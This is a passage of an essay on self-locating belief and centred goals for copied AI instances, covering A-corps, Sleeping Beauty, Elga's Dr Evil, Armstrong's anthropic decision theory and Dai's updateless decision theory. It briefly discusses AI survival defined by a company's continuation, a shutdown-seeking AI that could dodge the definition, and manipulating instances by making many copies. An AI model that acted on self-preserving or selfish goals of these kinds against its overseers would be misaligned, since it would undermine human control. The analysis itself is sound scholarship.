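Their solution is to let a legal institution draw the boundary. An *A-corp*, short for "algorithmic corporation", is a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Whoever has its private key can act for it and can issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as a token that allows one instance to authorise purchases of up to $100. The law attributes every action signed with these credentials to the A-corp rather than to the individual AIs behind it, so no court has to decide how many AIs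 there are.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to turn into coherent agents because AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything. A key-holder whose goal is for all its copies to help users together can safely share the key with them. If its goal is to be the helper itself, which they call an *indexical* goal, it will keep the key from its copies, because each copy would use the A-corp's resources for its own success. A-corps that share their keys with rivals will run out of money and disappear.

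They then suggest that AIs inside an A-corp may develop indexical goals about the company. If an instance wants to make users happy, "the relevant 'I' is the A-corp", and replacing the instance doesn't frustrate the goal as long as the company continues. In the terms used above, such a goal is uncentred across the members of one A-corp but centred across different A-corps. Two companies running the same weights could be rivals, and an instance that moved from one to the other would start working for its former competitor without any change in its weights or the wording of its goal.

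The argument for this suggestion is again that selection should favour A-corps whose AIs care about the company. That seems plausible, but it doesn't single out goals about the company. An A-corp could do just as well if its AIs shared an uncentred goal, or if one selfish instance held the key and gave everyone else very limited permissions. Arbel and colleagues' account allows for both. No A-corps exist yet, so nobody can check which of these would happen.

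The A-corp does offer a definition of survival that can be checked in a register. It survives if an operator ends one instance and the company continues, but it has been shut down if the company is dissolved, even if the weights still exist somewhere. Arbel and colleagues admit that this definition is incomplete, because an instance may also care about its own existence. The definition also fails for a shutdown-seeking AI, which could achieve its goal by having the company dissolved while all its processes kept running. Arbel and colleagues think that AIs without an A-corp would find it hard to buy computing power, so those processes might eventually stop, but only if sellers refuse to deal with them.

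## Beliefs about which copy one is

Even if a designer has settled that "I" means the running instance, a goal such as "that I get the credit" can't guide an instance that has no view about which instance it is. An instance that gives equal probability to being A and to being B may have no reason to prefer that A get the credit rather than B.

The general rule combines the goal with a belief. Let Cr(w, i) be an instance's *credence*, or degree of belief, that it is instance i in world w. Let u(w, i | a) be the value of the goal at that centred world if the instance performs act a. The expected utility of a is then

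EU(a) = Σ Cr(w, i) × u(w, i | a),

where the sum runs over every centred world that the instance considers possible.

If the goal is uncentred, an instance doesn't need to know which copy it is, because it can add up its credences about being each copy in a given world. It still needs to know how probable each world is, which is also disputed when the worlds contain different numbers of copies.

### One coin, one or two instances

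An operator tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she starts one instance. If it lands tails, she starts two and gives them identical inputs. Every instance knows about this arrangement. How confident should an instance be that the coin landed tails?

There are three centred worlds, and two well-known rules divide the credence between them differently.

| Rule | (heads, 1) | (tails, 1) | (tails, 2) | Credence in tails |
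|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The names come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under *self-sampling*, an instance reasons as if it were a random draw from all the members of some *reference class* in its world. If a world has prior probability P(w) and contains N members of the class, each member gets P(w)/N. The instance then rules out members whose inputs differ from its own and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Here the one instance under heads gets 1/2, and the two instances under tails get 1/4 each.

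*Self-indication* also multiplies each world's weight by its number of members, N, on the grounds that one's own existence favours worlds with more members. This cancels the division by N, so each centred world that fits the instance's inputs has weight P(w). All three have weight 1/2, which rescales to 1/3 each.

The difference can change what an instance does. Suppose its goal is "that I finish my report" and it can work either thoroughly or quickly. Thorough work succeeds with probability 0.9 if the instance is alone and 0.4 if it shares the machine with a copy, whatever the copy does. Quick work succeeds with probability 0.6 in either case. With a credence of 1/2 in tails, thorough work has an expected value of 0.65 and is the better choice. With a credence of 2/3, its expected value drops to about 0.57, and the instance should work quickly.

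A drawback of self-sampling is that the answer depends on the reference class. Suppose the operator also starts one copy with an unrelated prompt if the coin lands heads. If the class includes all copies of the model, half of its members have our instance's prompt on heads and all of them do on tails, so the credence in tails rises to 2/3. If the class includes only instances with this prompt, the credence stays at 1/2. A designer who wants instances to use this rule has to specify the class, and it is hard to see what would make one choice correct.

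Self-indication avoids this problem but has a stranger consequence. If a fair coin landing tails meant a trillion identical instances, an instance would be almost certain that the coin had landed tails before it had looked at anything. Bostrom imagines a "presumptuous philosopher" who reasons this way about physics and tells physicists not to bother with an experiment because one of their theories implies many more observers.

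### Halfers and thirders

Most arguments about these two answers concern Sleeping Beauty. In the version that *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) made famous, researchers put her to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Her wakings correspond to our instances. *Halfers* think that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, and *thirders* think it should be 1/3.

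The best argument for 1/2 is that Beauty learns nothing when she wakes. Her credence in heads was 1/2 before the experiment, and she already knew she would wake at least once, so waking rules out no possible world. A newly started instance had no earlier credence to keep, so the argument needs adjusting for it. A halfer can say instead that the chance of tails was 1/2, and that the instance's inputs don't favour tails because some instance would have received them whether the coin landed heads or tails.

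Thirders often point to frequencies. If the operator tossed the coin a thousand times, she would start about 1,500 instances, about 1,000 of them in tails runs. A halfer can reply that half the tosses would still be tails, and that the question was about the toss.

Elga's own argument, which doesn't rely on repetition, has two steps when applied to instances. First, suppose our instance learned that the coin had landed tails. It would have no reason to think it was instance 1 rather than instance 2, so (tails, 1) and (tails, 2) should have equal credence. Second, suppose the operator always starts instance 1 before tossing the coin to decide whether to start instance 2. This order shouldn't change anyone's credences. If our instance learned that it was instance 1, its credence in tails should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. So (heads, 1) and (tails, 1) should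 also have equal credence, and each of the three possibilities should have credence 1/3.

A halfer who starts from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has to reject the second step. If he learns that he is instance 1, he rules out (tails, 2) and rescales, so his credence in tails falls to 1/3, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it. David Lewis defended the halfer view and accepted this result, but many people find it hard to believe. Other halfers, called *double halfers*, try to avoid it by keeping their credence at 1/2 both before and after the news.

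| View | Credence in tails at the start | After learning "I am instance 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Bostrom's *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007) rejects both standard views in favor of a hybrid of this kind. He concedes that the hybrid appears to violate the ordinary rule for updating beliefs, but argues that it doesn't. So whether Elga's argument works against double halfers depends on how an agent should update beliefs about its own place in the world.

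### Updating beliefs that can stop being true

Elga thinks the Sleeping Beauty problem shows that we need a new account of how beliefs should change over time, whereas Lewis holds that centred worlds leave decision theory almost unchanged.

Under *conditionalization*, the standard Bayesian rule, an agent who learns E sets its new credence in X to its old credence in X given E. The rule suits someone gathering evidence about a fixed fact, such as the atomic number of lead. But once an agent is certain of something, conditionalization keeps it certain forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Perry's punctual professor, who at 11:30 is certain of "It is not now noon". This becomes false at noon, but conditionalizing cannot lower his credence in it or raise his credence that it is noon above zero. Richard Jeffrey's rule, which allows evidence to be uncertain,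 also fails here.

Forking causes the same trouble here as it did for the instance that remembered its old number. Suppose instance A is rightly certain that it is on machine 1. If the operator then copies A to machine 2 and tells both processes about the copying, each should doubt which machine it is on.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs. One is to translate a belief before carrying it forward, so that Wednesday's credence in "it rains today" becomes Thursday's credence in "it rained yesterday". This is harder after a fork, because "I will be on machine 1" is true of one of A's successors and false of the other. In Michael Titelbaum's approach, the agent carries over only beliefs whose truth values it is certain haven't changed.

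Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham instead propose updating credences in whole worlds first, then dividing each world's credence among its centres. Suppose the operator forks A only if the coin lands tails. The successors keep a credence of 1/2 in tails and divide it between the two machines. If one then learns that it is on machine 1, it can rule out neither world, since both contain a process on machine 1. Its credence in tails therefore stays at 1/2, as double halfers think it should.

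A drawback of this approach is that the same piece of news affects an instance's credences in two different ways. "I am on machine 1" rules out a centred world, but the instance doesn't simply rescale its remaining credences. Peter Lewis (2010) goes further in *Credence and self-location*, giving Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads but only 1/3 in the centred proposition that it is Monday and the coin landed heads. Both are true at the same one of the three centred worlds and at no other. He concludes that an uncentred proposition isn't a special kind of centred one. If he is right, we can't get the credence in a world by adding the credences of its centres, and the expected-utility formula would give different results depending on which kind of credence we use.

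### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Both rules in the coin case divide the credence in tails equally between the two instances. Elga defends this equal division in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his example, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable moon base when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and that the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences and reading the same message. It will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga considers whether Dr Evil should surrender.

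Elga thinks he should, because he can no longer be certain that he is Dr Evil. Elga's principle of *indifference* is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals at their centres are in states that feel exactly alike. Dr Evil should therefore have a credence of 1/2 that he is the duplicate. The principle doesn't imply the conclusion, which Elga calls absurd, that he should think himself equally likely to be a brain in a vat in some *other* possible world.

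The threat works only on an agent that cares what happens to itself, so Dr Evil's goals matter here as much as his credence. If he wants above all not to be tortured, surrender is sensible. If his goal is the uncentred "that Dr Evil's bomb destroy the Earth", the duplicate's surrender makes no difference to it, so he should carry on in case he is the one with the bomb.

A natural objection is that Dr Evil remembers growing up as Dr Evil and ought to trust his memories. Elga replies that we should trust our memories only if we have no special reason to doubt them. Dr Evil knows that two people now have these memories and that the memories mislead one of them about who he is. He can still trust them as a record of what happened to Dr Evil, including the childhood, while doubting that it happened to him.

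This reply seems right, but it shows only that Dr Evil should be *uncertain*. Elga uses a story about a man called Al to argue for equal credence. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In the crucial version, they wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes should have 10% credence in heads, because someone in exactly this state was going to wake either way. From this and two less controversial premises, he derives that when both wake, each should give equal credence to being Al and to being the duplicate.

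Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that this reasoning is circular. We can see why by letting *q* be the credence that one is Al, before taking into account that one has woken. On heads one wakes only if one is Al, and on tails only if one is the duplicate. By Bayes's theorem, the credence in heads after waking is

0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)).

This equals 10% only if *q* is 1/2. With *q* = 0.9, it is 50%. So the premise about waking holds only if the sleeper was already indifferent about who he was.

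Elga could answer that nobody should start with such a *q*, since Al learns only that *someone* woke in this state, which he knew would happen. But Elga argued in the case of Sleeping Beauty that a credence can rationally change without new information of this kind, if one's location becomes relevant to how the coin landed. Al's location does become relevant, because being Al now implies heads. The story therefore illustrates the principle but gives it little support.

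Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects instead that indifference principles confuse *uncertainty*, where we have no basis for assigning a probability, with *risk*, where we do. On this view, Dr Evil has learned that he might be the duplicate but not how likely that is. Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, defends an indifference principle, arguing partly that the usual reasons for favouring one hypothesis over another are missing here. The hypothesis that I am instance 1 is no simpler than the hypothesis that I am instance 2, and it explains no more.

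Elga admits some discomfort with the consequences of his principle. Dr Evil could have protected himself by stocking his base with brains in vats, all in the same state as his own and all set to be tortured if they *surrendered*. With 98 of these, there would be a hundred candidates for who he was, and he would be 98% confident that he was one of the brains, so he should hold out. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions. Copies of software are much easier to make than brains in vats. Anyone who can start enough identical copies and control what happens to them could influence an instance with a self-regarding goal, if it follows Elga's principle.

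### Whether bets can settle the question

If correct beliefs lead to good decisions, perhaps we can find the right credences by offering Beauty bets and seeing which view earns her the most. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows how badly this can go. In his game Three Awakenings, Beauty wakes on three days, without remembering the others, and presses Left or Right each time. There is no coin, so everyone agrees that she should give 1/3 to each day. At the end she receives:

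- $200 if she never pressed Right;
- $300 if she pressed Right once;
- nothing if she pressed Right twice;
- $100 if she pressed Right three times.

Suppose Beauty is sure that she presses the same button, Left or Right, on both of the other days. She is also a *causal* decision theorist, so she considers only the effects of her present act and takes her other acts as given. If the other two presses are Left, pressing Right now gets her $300 instead of $200. If they are Right, pressing Right now gets her $100 instead of nothing. So she presses Right every time and ends up with $100, when she could have had $200. She misses out on the extra $100 because she can't coordinate with herself, even though her beliefs about the day are perfect.

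Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads she plays the same game, and on tails she gets $100 for each press of Left. With the correct credence she keeps pressing Right, for an expected payout of $99. If she mistakenly gave tails 99%, she would press Left every time, for an expected payout of $201, more than twice as much. James Shaw had designed a game in which thirders do worse than they could, and counted this against them, but Conitzer's examples suggest that the game's structure may be at fault.

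Conitzer therefore turns to *additive* games, in which this problem can't arise. In these games, Beauty's acts don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and her total payout is the sum of the payouts from each waking. He proves that in every such game, a thirder who is a causal decision theorist maximises her expected total payout as calculated before the toss, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. Suppose pressing Left pays 3 when she wakes after heads, pressing Right pays 2 each time she wakes after tails, and everything else pays nothing. A halfer expects 3/2 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. A thirder expects 1 from Left and 4/3 from Right, so she presses Right. Over the whole experiment, always pressing Left has an expected payout of 3/2 and always pressing Right has an expected payout of 2, because on tails she collects the 2 twice.

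The proof works because a thirder's credence in each waking is proportional to the probability of the toss outcome that leads to it, which is also the waking's weight in the expected total. The result depends on causal decision theory. If Left pays 5 at a heads waking instead of 3, always pressing Left is worth 5/2 and beats Right. But a thirder who treats her choice as evidence of what she does at the other tails waking compares 5/3 with 8/3 and presses Right, because she counts the second waking in both her credence and her payout.

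Conitzer doesn't think his theorem settles the matter, because a halfer can reply that once she has woken, she no longer cares about the total calculated before the toss. This reply is hard to reject for a system of copies. The total payout over all instances is an uncentred goal. An operator who wants to maximise it in additive tasks does better with thirders, but the total is irrelevant to an instance whose goal is "that *I* get paid". If the operator instead cared about the *average* payout per instance in each experiment, Left would be worth 3/2 and Right 1, and halfers would serve her better.

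Conitzer matches the bets to self-regarding goals by imagining a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and receives her winnings immediately, in chocolate. Her choices should then reflect her beliefs about where she is. But there is no total by which to judge those choices from outside, and he doubts that we can learn much from such a restricted example that we didn't learn from the original problem.

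### If no credence is correct

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) argues for a more sceptical view, that in cases of *pure* self-locating uncertainty, rationality requires only that our credences obey the laws of probability. This kind of uncertainty is about which centre one occupies within a single world. Dr Evil has it, and so does either of two identical copies that know everything else about their system, much like Lewis's two gods. Adlam contrasts it with *superficially* self-locating uncertainty, which is really about which world is actual. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has this second kind, because in each possible world she wakes at one particular time that morning. Facts about how long people sleep therefore bear on her uncertainty.

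Adlam also considers what such credences are for. Suppose researchers make five copies of a woman, destroy the original, and keep the copies in comas for a year. They assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random and feed each in proportion to her number, so they end up with very different masses. When the copies wake, each bets on her number before she can notice her size. The copies are in the same state, so they all bet alike. They should bet on 1 if they want as many copies as possible to win, but on 10 if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass. In both cases they act as if their credences equalled the weights they give to one another's winnings. Adlam therefore compares such credences to a "caring measure", a term she takes from Hilary Greaves's work on quantum mechanics.

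In a pure case, once we decide how much each copy's winnings matter, we have nothing left to find out about which credence will do best, whereas with an ordinary coin we still have to find out whether the coin is fair.

Adlam also rejects the indifference principle as a requirement on belief. Equal credences work for dice because the process that produces the result is usually symmetrical, and they fail for loaded dice. No process assigns a person to one copy rather than another, so there is no such symmetry to justify equal credences. Builes argues that someone who favours the hypothesis that he is instance 1 must accept that his twin, with the same evidence, favours it too, and one of them will be wrong. Adlam replies that this is a problem only if we already assume there is one correct way to assign the credences.

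Adlam's practical argument is persuasive about what copies should do, but it describes a selfish agent rather oddly. An instance that wants the credit for itself cares about one instance and doesn't know which one that is. It doesn't care about instance 1 half as much as it cares about getting the credit. If its credences were part of its goal, changing its mind about how likely it was to be instance 1 would change what it wanted. Adlam can reply that no bet could show such a change of mind to be an improvement, and this seems true. Whether it matters depends on whether one thinks a belief must be judged by something beyond the believer's aims.

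If she is right, centred goals can still guide choice in many situations. An instance that knows which one it is can use its own column of u(w, i), and evidence bears on superficial uncertainty as before. When one act is best at every centre the instance might occupy, such as pressing a button that gives the credit to whoever presses it, any credences lead to the same choice.

In the remaining cases, evidence can't settle how to divide credence between the instances, so the designer has to. Suppose that in the choice between thorough and quick work, thorough work on tails succeeds with probability 0.8 at instance 1 and never succeeds at instance 2. Adlam sets mixed cases like this one aside, but suggests in a footnote that her view favours double halfers, so let the credence in tails be 1/2. If *c* is the share of that credence that goes to being instance 1, thorough work has an expected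 value of 0.45 + 0.4*c*. Quick work has an expected value of 0.6, so thorough work is better only if *c* is more than 0.375. On Adlam's view no value of *c* is the correct one, so a designer who wants a definite choice has to pick a value. Doing so in effect replaces the centred goal with an uncentred one, in which a world's value is the weighted average of its instances' values.

The replacement holds only while the instances don't know which is which. If they find out, *c* becomes 1 for instance 1, which should work thoroughly, and 0 for instance 2, which should work quickly.

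## Choosing when identical copies choose alike

Suppose instances A and B are identical copies, and each must either keep one credit for itself or send two credits to the other. Each has the goal "that I get as many credits as possible". If both keep, they get one credit each, and if both send, they get two each. They run the same computation on the same inputs, so B does whatever A does unless something random enters the computation. Their choices are *linked*, although neither choice affects the other.

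Decision theorists disagree about whether A may use the link between its choice and B's. A causal decision theorist takes B's choice as given. Whatever B does, A gets one more credit by keeping, so A keeps, B does the same, and they get one each. An evidential decision theorist treats its own choice as evidence about B's. If A sends, B is probably sending too, so both send and get two each.

Armstrong wanted a way of deciding such cases without first settling how likely an agent is to be each copy. He observes that these credences don't determine what an agent does anyway, because a halfer who reasons evidentially generally acts like a thirder who reasons causally. His *anthropic decision theory* relies only on things that both sides accept, namely the probability of each world as an outsider would judge it, the agent's utility function, and the fact that the copies decide alike. For each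 act a that the copies could all perform, the agent calculates

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(w | every copy does a),

and picks the act with the highest result. The formula has no term for which copy the agent is, so the type of goal has to settle what the credences used to settle. Armstrong distinguishes these types:

- *selfless*: the agent serves a cause and doesn't mind who benefits;
- *total concern*: it adds up the gains of all the copies;
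- *average concern*: it takes the mean of their gains;
- *selfish*: it counts only its own gain.

For the types that give every copy the same preferences, Armstrong justifies the formula by appealing to commitment. An agent that expects to be copied, and shares its copies' goals, would want to bind them to the best joint act, and he assumes that it can. He argues that a newly started instance, which has no earlier self to bind it, should decide as if it had one. His reason is that if Sleeping Beauty also forgot her life before the experiment, it would be odd for her to pay to get those memories back just to decide about a bet.

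### The price of a ticket

Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin and starts one instance on heads and two identical instances on tails. Each instance can pay x for a ticket that is worth 1 if the coin landed tails. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* uses this case, with people in cells instead of instances. On tails, both instances get the offer, and either both buy or neither does.

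| Goal | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain | Buys if x is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total concern | −x | 2(1 − x) | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Average concern | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

A selfless agent that spends its winnings on a cause acts like an agent with total concern, because the cause receives the winnings from both tickets. At a price of 0.6, an agent with total concern expects to gain 0.1 per toss, and an agent with average concern expects to lose 0.1. These last two agents stop buying at the prices where we would expect a thirder and a halfer, respectively, to stop, but both give tails a probability of 1/2.

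It is easy to get a third answer by mistake. Suppose an instance with total concern is a thirder, so its credence in tails is 2/3. It also reasons that if it buys on tails, its copy buys too, and that it cares about both tickets. It then calculates

(1/3)(−x) + (2/3) × 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3,

which is positive for any price below 4/5. At a price of 0.75 it expects to gain about 0.08, so it buys. But over a thousand tosses, such instances would lose 0.75 about 500 times and gain 0.25 about 1,000 times, a net loss of 125.

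The calculation counts the extra instance on tails twice, first by raising the credence from 1/2 to 2/3 and again by doubling the gain. To avoid this, an instance can use a credence of 2/3 and count only its own ticket, or use 1/2 and count both tickets. The threshold is 2/3 either way. The evidential thirder in Conitzer's additive game made the same mistake and pressed the wrong button.

If tails means N copies instead of two, an instance with total concern will buy the ticket at prices up to N/(N + 1), while one with average concern will still pay only up to 1/2. With a trillion copies, the instance with total concern would pay almost the full value of the ticket. The presumptuous philosopher seemed absurd because he was nearly certain of a theory he had not tested. Armstrong's altruistic philosopher bets the same way, but because a correct bet benefits an enormous number of people he cares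 about. Whether this seems less absurd probably depends on how one feels about bets with a small chance of a huge total gain.

Average concern has its own difficulty, because someone has to decide whom the average covers. Suppose it also covers eight unrelated instances that run whichever way the coin lands and never buy tickets. On heads, nine instances share a loss of x, and on tails, ten share a gain of 2(1 − x), so the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.64. As the number of unrelated instances grows, the threshold approaches 2/3. Armstrong points out that this closely parallels the reference class problem in self-sampling. An operator who measures the average gain per instance could change which tickets are worth buying just by adding unrelated instances to the average.

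### What a selfish instance should pay

The formula doesn't determine what a selfish instance should pay, because the instance's gain depends on which one it is. Armstrong finds two versions of selfishness that lead to different prices. To compare them, suppose that on heads the operator picks A or B at random and starts only that one. The table gives the values for A.

| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
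|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only A runs | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only B runs | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both run | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected gain | | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Buys if x is below | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish instance cares about one particular process, while a psychologically selfish one cares about whichever process has its state of mind. On heads, the psychologically selfish instance therefore identifies with B if only B runs. On tails, it still ignores the other copy's ticket. The dispute is therefore only about the middle row, a world in which A doesn't run. The zero in that row is a default value of the kind a launcher needs to decide which instances to start. Any other fixed number would give the same threshold, because it would apply whether or not the copies bought tickets. The price changes only if the value in that row depends on what B pays.

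One can argue for 2/3 by imagining an adviser who is assigned to A before the toss and wants A to have as much money as possible. The adviser loses nothing when A never runs, so he tells A to buy at any price below 2/3. Someone who favours 1/2 can reply that A and B are exactly alike, and that on heads the one instance that runs is "me", whichever machine it is on.

Even the physical version depends on how the operator chooses. If she always starts A on heads and adds B only on tails, a policy of buying the ticket benefits A at prices below 1/2 and B at any price below 1, because B exists only when the ticket wins. The copies can't tell which of them is which, so they need the same price limit. If A's gain has weight k and B's has weight 1 − k, that limit is 1/(1 + k). Equal weights give 2/3 again, but the goal "that I gain as much as possible" doesn't require equal weights.

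Armstrong needs a further principle for selfish copies, because their preferences differ and an earlier self can't simply bind them. He assumes that two situations call for the same decision if they offer the same possible linked choices and the same utilities to each agent. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object that this assumes the link. He replies that selfish agents would all gain from a general agreement to follow the principle. That is a good reason to want such an agreement, but less clearly a reason for an instance to follow the principle when no agreement exists.

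### One prize for two copies

Total and average concern both give the copies a shared goal. Suppose a single credit is available, and A and B can each try to take it or yield. If both try to take it, their requests collide and neither gets it. If both yield, it expires. Identical deterministic copies will always waste the credit because they can't act differently.

Two linked copies can do better if each uses private random numbers, because they then share only the *probability* of taking the credit. If each takes it with probability p, exactly one does so with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, reached at p = 1/2. With a hundred copies, the best probability for each is 1/100, and exactly one takes the credit about 37% of the time.

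The best value of p is 1/2 whether the goal is "that some instance gets it" or "that I get it", because each instance's own chance is p(1 − p), half of the joint chance. But a selfish instance that reasons causally won't choose p = 1/2. If the other copy takes the credit with probability 1/2, taking it gives this copy a 1/2 chance and yielding gives it none. So it takes, its copy reasons in the same way, and neither gets the credit. An impartial causal instance has no reason to prefer taking, since taking and yielding both give a 1/2 chance that exactly one of them gets the credit.

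Repetition helps if the credit is still available after a failed attempt. With p = 1/2 in each round, the chance that somebody has it after ten rounds is 99.9%. A coin that both copies can see doesn't help by itself, because they react to the same result in the same way. It helps only if each copy also knows whether it is A or B, so that they can follow a rule such as "A takes it on heads and B on tails".

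A shared coin toss is useful when copies need to match their choices without being predictable. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a footballer who chooses a direction for her penalty before the whistle, forgets it, and chooses again as she kicks. She can score only if the two choices match, but if she always goes left, the goalkeeper will jump left. If she tosses a coin each time, her choices fail to match half the time. A single toss that she could see on both occasions would let her match her choices and stay unpredictable.

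The simplest way to allocate one prize is to give the copies different inputs. If the operator sends the number 1 to A and 2 to B, both can run the rule "take it if your number is 1", and exactly one copy will always take it. B has a reason to yield if it has the impartial goal, because a collision would waste the credit. But if its goal is "that I get it", B gets nothing whether it yields or not, so even a tiny bonus for taking would make it break the rule.

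### Before and after the copying

Both copies could have welcomed that rule before they knew their numbers. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai (2023) uses this kind of conflict to argue that "Indexical values are not reflectively consistent." His "indexical values" are what we have called centred goals. An agent with such goals may, by its own standards, want to replace them.

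In a comment on an earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai gives an example that we can adapt to instances. A is about to be copied into A1 and A2. After the copying, only A1 can choose between one unit for itself and two units for A2. Before the copying, A expects to have an equal claim to be either successor, so it expects 1/2 unit if A1 keeps the one unit and 1 unit if A1 gives A2 the two units. A therefore wants A1 to give A2 the two units. But once A1 exists and cares only about itself, it would rather keep the one unit. If A can rewrite its own goals before the copying, it has a reason to stop being selfish.

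Linked choice doesn't help here, because A2 has nothing to choose. In the opening example, sending credits was evidence that the sender would receive some, but A1 gets nothing in return for giving. This example requires A to care about both successors beforehand. If "I" meant only the process that stays on the original machine, and that process was A1, A would already want A1 to keep the unit, and there would be no conflict.

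Dai compares several designs for a selfish agent. One defines the agent's utility by its own perceptions. Another lets its utility function change as it observes more, so that it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations. He finds that neither is reflectively consistent. A third design, which is consistent, gives the agent a named goal, in the form of a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent from the start. Dai notes that this design can't explain human selfishness, since nobody is born with a description of himself in his brain. A developer could write such a description for an AI instance, but it would have the same problem as a serial number when the instance is forked.

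In a reply to Dai, Vanessa Kosoy argues that committing in advance to care about one's copies is always sensible, so an agent that doesn't is irrational. She compares such agents to people whose impatience makes them disagree with their later selves, and thinks rational agents should negotiate to resolve disagreements with both copies and later selves. This advice is convincing for A before the copying, but less so for A1, who has the unit within reach and whose predecessor never made the commitment. A2 has nothing to offer in a negotiation, and negotiating would not advance A1's own goal. An instance started from scratch may not have had a predecessor who could commit it to anything.

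### Updateless decision theory

Dai devised *updateless decision theory* (UDT) partly to deal with puzzles about copies, and Armstrong presents his own theory as UDT applied to those puzzles. An updateless agent chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every input it might receive. It picks the policy that is best by the probabilities it had before receiving any input, then follows it. In the copying example, with utility equal to the total number of units, the policy "if you are offered the choice, give" is worth 2 and "keep" is worth 1. A1 therefore gives, and it isn't tempted to reconsider because it doesn't recalculate what is best from its own position.

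The theory also handles copies that receive different inputs. Both copies can follow the policy "Take it if your number is 1", even though only one of them will take it. Neither needs a credence about which copy it is, since the policy is judged by how the whole world turns out.

That judgement requires a utility function of the form U(w). If we use a centred goal u(w, i) instead, we have to put something in for i before we can compare "give" and "keep". With A1 we get "keep", and with either A2 or the sum of the two we get "give". UDT has no rule for choosing among these. Dai says that it "solves" the problem of indexical values only by implicitly assuming, through the type of its utility function, that the agent has none. So an updateless agent avoids the conflict because its goal is uncentred, and this doesn't show how an agent with the goal "that I get it" could be consistent.

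The same assumption affects the ticket price. Under UDT, the recommended price is 2/3 for total concern and 1/2 for average concern, so the apparent dispute about probability becomes a difference in preferences. Dai asks whether this is right and, if so, where the preferences come from. In a designed system, someone can at least choose them, but the goal "maximise your winnings" doesn't specify which of the two an instance should adopt.

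UDT is also unfinished. The post *SUDT* sets out a simplified version for problems about copies, but says that the only games anyone has an idea how to solve with it are very symmetric. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time. They also sketch basic results for several versions of UDT.

A defender of selfishness could try to supply the missing U(w). Suppose an instance that has received the input o decides to care, from now on, about exactly those instances that have received o. It can define

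U_o(w) = Σ u(w, i), summed over the instances i in w that have received o.

This has one value per world, so UDT can use it, and the instance seems to have remained selfish.

In A1's case, if o is the message "you have the choice", U_o counts only A1, because only A1 has received it, and so A1 keeps the unit. A1's goal is stable from then on, but A1 still acts against what A wanted before the copying. If A had adopted the function beforehand, using an input that both successors remember, U_o would count A1 and A2 equally, and A1 would give. The function therefore depends on when the agent adopts it. An agent that works out a new function with every new input has the changing design that Dai rejected.

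The proposal also changes what the agent wants. When two identical copies adopt U_o, each values the other's gain as much as its own. Suppose that an hour later they have different inputs, and B can hand A a credit that would otherwise expire. Under U_o, B will do so, whereas the original goal, "that I get it", gave it no reason to. Using a sum in U_o is a further choice, and an average would lower the price of a ticket from 2/3 to 1/2. So a selfish agent can make itself consistent, but it does this by giving up its original goal, which is the one Dai's claim was about.

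### Planning beforehand and choosing on the spot

An agent might want to depart from its plan for reasons other than centred goals. Game theorists have found a similar problem in games of *imperfect recall*, in which a player forgets something she once knew. Tewolde and colleagues point out that these games also describe several copies of an agent running in the same environment, when one copy doesn't know what another has just learned. They give the example of an AI that its developers test in simulation and then deploy in the real world, where it has to act without knowing what it did in the test.

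Battigalli (1997) discusses an argument by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that the best plan in such a game can be one that the player later wants to abandon, even though her preferences over outcomes never change. In their best-known example, an absent-minded driver passes two motorway exits that look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he has to make the same choice at both exits, the best plan is to drive on, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he may think it equally likely to be either one. Leaving then has an expected value of 2, so he wants to leave, but if he does, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

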